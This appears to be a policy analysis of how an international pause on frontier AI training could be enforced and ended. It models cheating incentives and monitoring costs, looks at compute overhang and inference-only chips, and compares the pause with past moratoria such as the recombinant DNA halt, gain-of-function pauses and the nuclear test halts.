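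A short window matters only if a government wants to cheat. To find out when it would, Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes, using the same values for both countries. Survival is worth 1, and control over the world's strategic future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do.

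| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pause together than race, but each does better by advancing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore race and get 1.0.

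Carlsmith argues that the real situation may be easier than that. If building superintelligence is dangerous enough, a country might prefer to wait, provided its rival waits too. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if it expects the other to.

Gan's numbers are close to those of a stag hunt. If a lone breakout carried a 35% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%, it would be worth 0.65 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.45, slightly less than pausing together. A government that believed this would not need to be deterred from breaking out. But Carlsmith acknowledges that some governments may not believe the danger is real, and they might race whatever others did.

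### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme. If the response window is *w* months, they detect it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts, and the cheat gets the racing value of 1.0. If they miss it, the cheat gets 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

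3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters cheating is 0.383/w. Halving the window doubles it.

Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of m detections a month costs each country 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 detections a month. The monitoring needed rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches this limit when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause, after which the pause needs more monitoring than either country will pay for.

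| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (detections a month) | Value of pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race (worth 1.0) than pay for the inspections. Plan A's pause is meant to last about five years, well past that point.

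Deterrence of this kind would not reassure a nervous government. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring makes cheating a bad bet on average, but it would still fail to detect 68% of breakouts in time. Cutting that figure to 10% would take a detection rate of 0.192 a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

### What would buy more time

In the 36-month pause that Gan studies, halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. The time the leader needs to restart its programme also matters. If it needed two months, it could sustain the agreement only until month 10.9.

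AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes one way to make monitoring cheaper. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies, using monitoring systems the companies already run. They could read internal messages, code and records of compute use, but could not change anything.

However, inspectors might take home what they learned. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not this loss of secrecy. In his model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while leaks through inspectors would shorten it.

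The agreement could also require both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32%. He applies that cut to the game, lowering the risk from 10% to 6.8% when both countries pause. Pausing becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Some of this benefit would disappear if inspectors had to spend much more to verify the research.

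Rivals with equal compute would have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could then begin only if monitoring became cheaper. For now, the United States and China are far from equal in compute. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus in November 2026 that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

### Why a nearby restart date helps

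A breakout is less useful to the follower if the leader is about to resume anyway. The leader stays exposed until it detects the breakout and restarts, or until the pause ends on schedule, whichever comes first. In a 36-month pause, a follower that breaks out at month 31.8 has 4.2 months left, just long enough to catch up. If it breaks out later, the leader restarts on schedule before the follower can catch up.

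Based on the same numbers, a 24-month pause seems able to run its full course without cheaper monitoring. At month 18, the response window is 7.10 months, which is still above the critical length, and only six months of the pause remain. From then on, the leader would resume training before the follower could catch up. In a 36-month pause, the follower could catch up first, because at month 24 it would need only 5.74 months and the leader would still have 12 months to wait.

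A pause that ends only when researchers meet a safety condition may never get this protection, because nobody knows how much longer the pause will last. A series of short pauses would provide it only if the parties could let each one lapse. If everyone expected the parties to renew each pause, the leader would be as exposed as before.

### How much a pause lowers the risk

In Gan's simulations, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A joint 12-month pause with safety research cuts this to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country develops AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country then stops the other's programme.

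If the second country instead continues until it reaches the same level, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79% rather than 7%. In these simulations, the follower does safety research at only half the leader's rate, and its programme remains dangerous after the leader has finished. The benefit of the pause therefore depends mostly on what happens after the first country reaches that level, which Gan assumes without explaining.

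Whether a pause helps also depends on when it starts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan's companion paper, considers a single lab whose AI can already automate the engineering behind machine learning. A 12-month pause at that point adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waits, but reduces the hazard accumulated afterwards by 0.201. A pause that starts more than 12.8 months later does more harm than good, because the models the lab keeps running are more dangerous by then.

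The game assumes lower risks than these simulations. If governments believed the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by joining such a deadly race. Its threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement would hold only until month 10.4. If unrestrained development by the leader alone carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, pausing would be worth less, so the agreement would barely last beyond its first day.

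Gan says that there is no evidence to guide his values for survival and control, and he does not present 18.9 months as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, so a breakout is worth attempting only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead.

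### Better algorithms make hidden chips more powerful

In Gan's model, the response window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, but in reality better algorithms could still shorten it. Carlsmith points out that any compute outside a pause becomes "increasingly potent" as methods improve, provided its owners can get those methods.

By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of a paused leader's compute would match the leader's performance in a little over two years, and one with 1% would take about four and a half. This progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI systems that did research could speed it up.

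Other estimates vary widely. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) reports that the compute needed has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The outsider with 10% of the leader's compute would need about two years at the slowest rate, but less than seven months at the fastest. Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research for a pause to last more than a few months.

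Research is much harder to monitor than data centres. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for at least a few years. But he warns that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would itself be frightening.

Governments could lower the training limit as algorithms improved, but then they would have to track ever smaller clusters. *Is a pause enforceable* raises the possibility that every such policy has a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. The paper it introduces, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), covers specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics cards to later research. Barnett thinks controlling compute would no longer work if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

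### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would deal directly with the growth of compute. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training requires. Some could have an approved model's weights built into the hardware. As the new chips arrived, governments would phase out the old ones, so the compute available for training would shrink.

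Three of the researchers wrote in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They rely on the chip industry being concentrated in a few companies. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it buys the mirrors for them from a single German firm. Cheating on a useful scale would also be hard to hide. Fithian, a co-author of the proposal, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months.

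In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) also argues that a pause has to target chips. This approach would still let people use AI, which might make the pause easier to sustain politically. It would also make model-specific chips a better investment, because companies would no longer replace their models every few months.

The first few years would be the hardest. Existing chips could still train models until the replacements arrived, so inspectors would have to find nearly all of the existing chips and check what they were being used for. Fithian says the verification tools are still in development. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, nobody had yet demonstrated a check strict enough to ensure chips supposedly doing inference were not secretly training.

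A decade also looks optimistic unless algorithmic progress slows sharply. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would in principle need only about two after ten years. If it became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the run would still need about 1,700. Even a small fraction of the old chips, if governments had missed them, could then be enough for the run.

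Inference itself could make a pause harder to hold. Barnett warns that a model capable of automating AI research could bring rapid algorithmic progress without any large training runs. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that AI could not improve itself by training successors on inference-only chips. But a model running on those chips could still design better methods for someone with hidden training chips. Governments could refuse to approve models with that ability, but they would have to do so before companies built the models into millions of chips.

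The researchers also acknowledge that the United States and China would both have to agree and remain patient, and that companies with approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

### A limit set by breakout time

Another approach is to set a minimum response window and adjust the limits to preserve it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, the parties would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models and chips to something catastrophically dangerous. If the estimate fell below an agreed minimum, such as two years, they would tighten the limits.

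They could do this by allowing fewer chips or only weaker models. If a new algorithm made cheating easier, that would be a reason to tighten the rules, whereas a fixed cap on training runs would stay the same.

Nobody can measure the breakout time. Suppose a dangerous model needs ten times as much compute as a secret project has. Under Barnett's range of estimates, better algorithms alone could close that gap in anywhere from less than seven months to two years. The parties could aim for a breakout time of three years in the hope of getting at least one, but a more cautious government would want a larger margin, and a government that wanted looser limits could always produce a more optimistic estimate. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to recognise the point of no return, so he recommends acting early.

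Tightening the limits could also mean withdrawing models that companies had already trained. Inspectors cannot confirm that every copy of a model is gone in the way they can watch workers dismantle a centrifuge. Barnett notes that the weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that had deleted all its copies could not prove it, and its rivals would have to plan as if it still had one.

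## How fast would AI advance if a pause ended suddenly?

If a ban on large training runs ended overnight, developers could immediately use the chips and better methods that had accumulated during the ban, and AI might gain years' worth of capability in a few months. This is the compute overhang argument. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by the research group AI Impacts, the argument holds only if the ban ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then catch up with where they would otherwise have been.

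A pause can end suddenly even when the end is expected. A planned expiry date or a fulfilled exit condition could remove the whole limit in a day, as could a court ruling or a repeal, unless something replaces it.

### What builds up during a pause

Astral Codex Ten gives the simplest form of the argument, which is that a pause slows work on methods slightly, because researchers have fewer large models to test them on, but doesn't slow hardware at all. When the pause ended, developers would go straight to a model much more powerful than anyone had seen, skipping the series of slightly stronger models whose problems they would otherwise have fixed along the way.

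If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it doubles six times during a three-year pause, and developers end the pause with 64 times as much compute as they had at the start. They add almost no compute if governments also freeze chip production.

Better methods increase effective compute, which counts them as if they were extra chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts recent growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1,000 in three years.

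AI methods could still improve during a freeze on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that they improve about 3.5-fold a year, or 43-fold over three years. But its forecasts are based on a model in which researchers need compute for experiments to find better methods, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task AI can complete. If that is right, freezing chips would also slow the improvement in methods, and the gain over three years would be much less than 43-fold.

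### Two ways progress could resume

AI Impacts describes two simplified models. In one, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume progress at the old rate from where they stopped. The table shows capability gained since the start of a three-year pause, measured in years of normal progress.

| Time since the pause began | No pause | Catch-up | Old rate |
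|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, just before the pause ends | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years, just after it ends | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The post puts the truth somewhere in between but doesn't specify where. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives equations for one such case. In that case, a lab working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, and compute grows 64-fold over a three-year pause, which makes research eight times as fast. The lab then needs about 3.6 months instead of 18, but it still finishes almost 22 months later than it would have without the pause.

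The same equations imply that after a one-year pause, the restart takes about 11 months and the lab finishes about five months later than it would have without a pause. On these assumptions, a pause causes a real delay overall but makes the period after it much more hurried.

How much a company loses by pausing alone also depends on which model is right. If developers catch up immediately after a pause, the company regains its lead when it resumes, provided that no rival has done anything decisive in the meantime. If progress resumes at the old rate, the company never makes up the lost time. So two common objections to a pause, that it would cause a sudden jump and that it would waste the leader's advantage, can't both be fully right for a company pausing alone.

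### What would decide how fast developers catch up

One of AI Impacts' cruxes is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been only slightly weaker, compute drives most of the progress, and developers could quickly turn a stockpile of chips into capability. If it would have been much weaker, the chips would be far less useful without advances in methods and data like those made after 2018.

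The speed of progress after a pause also depends on whether a company could suddenly do a much larger training run without wasting most of the compute. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would probably go better if the company had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Some improvements in method work only at large scale, so researchers may not discover them while the largest runs are illegal.

Better models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue, investors, talented staff and usage data, and by helping with research. A paused company would miss some of these benefits, which is why AI Impacts considers a full catch-up unlikely. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because the models that would stay in service already earn a lot of money and do much of the companies' coding.

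The most alarming estimate comes from Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Under Plan A, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks (5² = 25 times faster). If the deal collapsed in 2040, the same explosion would take about 14 hours (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

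The 14-hour figure is hard to believe. As one reader pointed out in a comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, some steps take time regardless of compute. If an experiment must run for a week, a million extra chips won't produce the result on the first day. The two-week figure is less extreme but still uncertain. Another estimate is that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Over that range, a hundredfold change in compute would change the speed by a factor of about 12 to 64.

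Plan A would also create a stock of published methods that an international body had judged too dangerous to use. If the deal collapsed, every developer could apply them immediately.

### Would anyone keep buying the chips?

A pause might reduce the overhang by reducing demand for advanced chips. AI companies are among the main customers, and a ban on training would remove one of their reasons for buying more. Investors might also put their money elsewhere, and students might choose other careers. Investors could return quickly after a pause, but rebuilding the workforce would take longer.

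But companies also need chips to run existing models, and Scher and colleagues would let those models stay in service. The simplest option from the AI Futures Project would go further and make companies use all their compute to serve customers, so they could keep earning money from new chips throughout the pause. The project's researchers also expect people to keep finding cheaper ways to run models, and warn that companies might generate training data in advance. Both would help companies restart quickly.

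Demand for chips would probably stay high in a pause that stopped only the largest training runs. It would fall further if governments stopped most AI research or if people lost interest in existing models. High demand would matter less under a hardwired pause, because new chips would add little to the compute available for training.

### Has this happened with other technologies?

In late 2023, a researcher from the group that wrote the list of cruxes searched for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from two collections, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies. He looked for cases where steady progress paused, then grew rapidly back to its old trend. For each case he found, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned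 and later allowed again.

He found no clear example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not really resume until 1963. By then, private buyers could get jet engines developed for aircraft. Drivers broke the record repeatedly for two years, but it never quite got back to its earlier trend.

Optical cables fit the pattern better, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since engineers needed three improvements at once before the next generation would work. Alcohol was a possible test of a full ban, because the United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933 while industry generally became more efficient. He could not find usable figures on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper.

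He concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. That makes a sudden end less likely, but it doesn't suggest that progress would be slow if a pause did end suddenly.

The search is useful evidence that an overhang isn't inevitable. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a pause ended suddenly, because outside events rarely halt a technology while its main input keeps improving. Most of the several hundred graphs therefore couldn't have shown an overhang even if overhangs were common.

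AI may also differ from land speed records. Engineers with a faster engine must still design, build and test the next car, and the engine can't help them design it. AI researchers can often get a better model by applying known methods to more compute, and can then use that model in further research. If compute is the main constraint on AI progress, a stockpile of it would matter more than a stockpile of jet engines did. Companies would also have enormous financial incentives to use idle training capacity, whereas land speed records attract little money.

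### Releasing the same compute gradually

Relaxing the limit on training runs in stages could avoid a jump. For example, after the same three-year pause, the limit could rise fourfold every six months. Both compute columns show multiples of the level when the pause began.

| Months after the pause | Compute available | Limit on training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 12 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
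| 24 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 36 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

If the parties lifted the limit all at once, developers could use 64 times as much compute on the first day. If they raised it in steps, nobody would train on more than four times the previous limit, and the backlog would take three years to clear. If they only doubled the limit every six months, the backlog would never clear, because the supply of chips would grow just as fast.

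A lab with more chips does not have to go faster. The lab in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* normally spends half its compute on capability research. After a three-year pause, it could match its old pace with one sixty-fourth of that share, or less than 1% of its compute, and use the rest for customers and safety work.

Steps work only while the parties enforce them. If the arrangement collapsed after 12 months, developers would still have 16 times as much compute as the limit allowed. Davidson would therefore rather freeze chip production from the start and let capability grow slowly through better methods. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres once companies had built them.

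His alternative has drawbacks too. Secret projects can copy methods more easily than they can acquire chips. Large models that reason in readable text may also be safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* still suggests working out a version that limits mainly compute, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

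### When is a fast restart dangerous?

How fast AI would advance after a pause ended suddenly is a separate question from how dangerous that advance would be. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 list of unresolved problems, includes both whether stockpiled compute would create an overhang and whether the overhang would be dangerous.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses assumed figures to roughly estimate how much each could matter. In its example, a lab that never pauses has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe on its way to top-expert AI. The alternatives below all start with a one-year pause.

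| What the lab learns about safety | Pace after the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old pace | About 76% |
| Nothing | Faster, using the extra compute | About 70% |
| A year of intensive research, all still useful later | Old pace | About 15% |
| The same research, but half its value fades by the end | Old pace | About 31% |

Safety knowledge changes the result by as much as 60 percentage points, while speed changes it by only about 5. Faster progress slightly improves the lab's result because the lab spends less time running each dangerous model.

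The first of these results depends on the questionable assumption that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is and not on how quickly the lab gets there. People who worry about an overhang disagree, because they expect a hurried lab to miss warning signs that it would otherwise have had time to investigate. If they are right, a fast restart could easily raise the risk.

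Researchers at the AI Futures Project think time is most valuable late in AI development, when AI systems can help with alignment. A large overhang would shorten that period in particular. If the pause collapsed and several countries started racing, this would be worse, because a lab that found a problem would be reluctant to stop and fix it. If the parties had instead agreed to end the pause and had tested new safety methods during it, they could reasonably go somewhat faster.

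The harm also depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a pause. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to cause extinction, speeding it up could add little risk. If the risk were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could create most of the danger.

### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Climate researchers have studied a similar problem, which they call termination shock. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove greenhouse gases. If the spraying stopped while concentrations of those gases were still high, the warming it had hidden would arrive within years instead of decades.

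Parker and Irvine (2018) argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that termination shock was less likely than many people assumed. The particles take months to fall out of the atmosphere, so governments would have time to start spraying again. If they kept spare equipment and a few powerful countries supported the programme, it could survive almost anything short of an extreme catastrophe. Tang and Kemp (2021) focused on such catastrophes in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*. A war or pandemic severe enough to stop the spraying could bring rapid warming just when societies were least able to cope.

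Both kinds of shock depend on how much has built up unseen and how soon someone can restore the protection. Over a three-year pause, a 64-fold increase builds up if compute keeps growing, but very little does if there is a freeze on chips. Plan A's closest equivalent to spare equipment is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy that side's data centres and withhold permission.

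Davidson doubts this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, which could be too long. The government that had kept its word would also have to decide to strike, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that keeps both sides from attacking in nuclear deterrence could here stop a government from enforcing the deal.

The comparison also fails because the incentives differ. Almost every country would suffer if the spraying stopped, so many would want to restart it, but a country that abandons an AI pause may hope to gain a decisive lead. Restarting the spraying would also cool the planet again, whereas restarting an AI pause would not remove the models developers had trained while it was lifted, especially if copies of the weights had spread.

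## How have moratoria and arms limits in other fields ended?

Governments and scientists have halted other dangerous or contested activities before, and many of those halts are over. These are among the best known:

| Case | What stopped | Stated exit | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Scientists agreed in 1975 to proceed under strict rules | Research under rules that gradually loosened |
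| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | New US funding for work that makes certain viruses more dangerous | A new policy, within about a year | The policy came in December 2017 | Case-by-case review |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | US funding for a wider range of such work | A new policy, due in 120 days | Still in force in November 2026 | A lasting funding ban on the most dangerous work |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | All American, British and Soviet tests | One year at a time, during treaty talks | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 | A record number of tests in 1962, then a partial ban |
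| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Most battleship building | End of 1936 at the earliest, with two years' notice | Japan gave notice in 1934 | Much larger battleships |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Most missile defences | None, but either side could leave with six months' notice | The United States left in 2002 | American interceptors, later new Russian weapons |
| New START, 2011 | Growth of long-range nuclear forces | Ten years, plus one extension of up to five | Expired in February 2026 | Too recent to judge |
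| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Catches by member states | A review by 1990 | Still in force | Japan left in 2019 |

### Halts that ended with new rules

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut, and some of their colleagues worried about what other genes might be put into it. In a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

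They wanted the halt to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". They also called for an international conference early the following year, which would be an opportunity to decide whether the work could resume.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They had found the hazards extremely difficult to evaluate, so they could hardly have claimed to meet the first condition, and they relied on the second. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they adopted the principles that every experiment should have containment built into its design and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Most of the work could then go ahead, though the vote was not unanimous.

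The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and exit showers. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The middle level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and the highest required researchers to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

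Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the guidelines allowed for amendments as researchers learned more. The guidelines lasted much longer than the halt. NIH did not propose a full replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026), just over 50 years after introducing them.

Everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists protested it. It helped that the halt lasted only seven months before the conference. The NIH also funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the later guidelines. No government agency has that kind of control over AI companies, which mostly raise their own money.

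In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, for example to find out which mutations would let bird flu spread between mammals. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily, and let agency heads grant exceptions for urgent work.

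The funding pause for gain-of-function research was to end when officials adopted a new policy on the research, following a study of its risks and benefits. They hoped to finish in less than a year, but took three years and two months. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and didn't finish its own recommendations until 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The Department of Health and Human Services issued its framework for reviewing experiments on 19 December 2017, and NIH announced that funding could resume the same day in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

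Anyone could confirm that the condition had been met by reading the new policy. But the condition required only a written policy, and nobody had to show that the experiments had become safer or that the new reviews worked. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected specifically to one of the framework's eight criteria, which required researchers to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. He pointed out that only the dangerous experiment could answer with certainty whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Researchers could therefore always satisfy the criterion by asking a narrow enough question. An AI developer could do something similar if regulators asked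 whether a larger model was necessary but let the developer define the purpose.

The pause had also been incomplete. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH head Francis Collins said the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout. After 2017 there was no sudden rush, because each project within the framework's scope first had to pass a review. But critics thought successive policies had failed to restrict the most dangerous work, Reason (2025) reported.

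In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, to last "at least until" officials had completed another policy, due within 120 days, by 2 September (White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)). The policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, permanently bars federal funding for the work it defines as dangerous. Agencies may fund borderline projects once an independent body has reviewed them.

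Even then the suspension continued. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will end only when agencies have issued guidance (due within 120 days) and set up the review body (due within 90). The policy itself gives 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a web page on rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still listed the research as paused. By then the suspension, which might have lasted four months, had lasted more than 18.

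Trump's words "at least" had allowed for this, and a rule that nobody is ready to apply would be a poor reason to restart. But a delay has drawbacks too. Infectious disease experts worry that the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

Both gain-of-function pauses continued by default when officials missed their deadlines. Under Finke's five-year plan for AI, however, missing the deadline could end the pause. The plan also requires rival governments to agree on the conditions. That is harder than getting the departments of one government to agree, and one government overran its target by more than two years.

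### A halt that collapsed

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and stopped testing while they talked. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time if the talks made progress, including on inspection. The governments hurried to finish their tests before the pause began, and the United States carried out 77 in 1958, compared with 32 the year before.

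The talks continued without producing a treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not test unless the West did. From then on the halt rested only on these statements, and France, which had not joined it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961, as a crisis over Berlin grew, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume nuclear testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The public learned of the decision at the end of August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Soviet scientists carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the most powerful human-made explosion.

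The United States was ready for small tests but not for large ones. It resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961, but its main series of atmospheric tests did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet restart. In March 1962, President Kennedy explained that laboratories could not keep their best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen. He promised never again to offer a moratorium without inspection.

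Inspection would not have solved Kennedy's problem, however, because the Soviet government had announced the resumption and the explosions were obvious. The delay came from the time the United States needed to restart its own tests. In Gan's model of an AI pause, where a follower catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted, a leader that needed eight months to restart would have no time left to respond after a pause of about 14 months. The United States could tolerate the delay because its nuclear arsenal was far larger, and no single Soviet test could cancel that lead. A leader in AI might have a smaller advantage to protect it while it restarts.

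The surge that followed resembles the overhang people fear after an AI pause mainly when 1962 is viewed alone. The two countries carried out 175 tests that year, more than in any other, but they averaged 61 a year from 1959 to 1962, compared with 48 in 1957 and 111 in 1958. So they roughly caught up with the earlier pace, or fell well short of it, depending on whether the pre-moratorium rush counts as normal. The number of tests is also only a rough guide to progress in weapons, since designers kept working on paper throughout the moratorium.

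Efforts to limit testing continued after the collapse and succeeded with an agreement narrower than the informal halt. In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspection.

### Treaties that ended by notice or expiry

Negotiators rarely specify when a treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed nine agreements on arms and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was met. They deal mainly with states that want to leave before then.

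Some of these treaties need no plan for lifting their bans. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, do not expect such weapons to become acceptable. Most people who want an AI pause, however, expect AI development to resume. A treaty with technical exit conditions would therefore have no close model among the agreements Finke studied, and diplomats would have to invent much of it.

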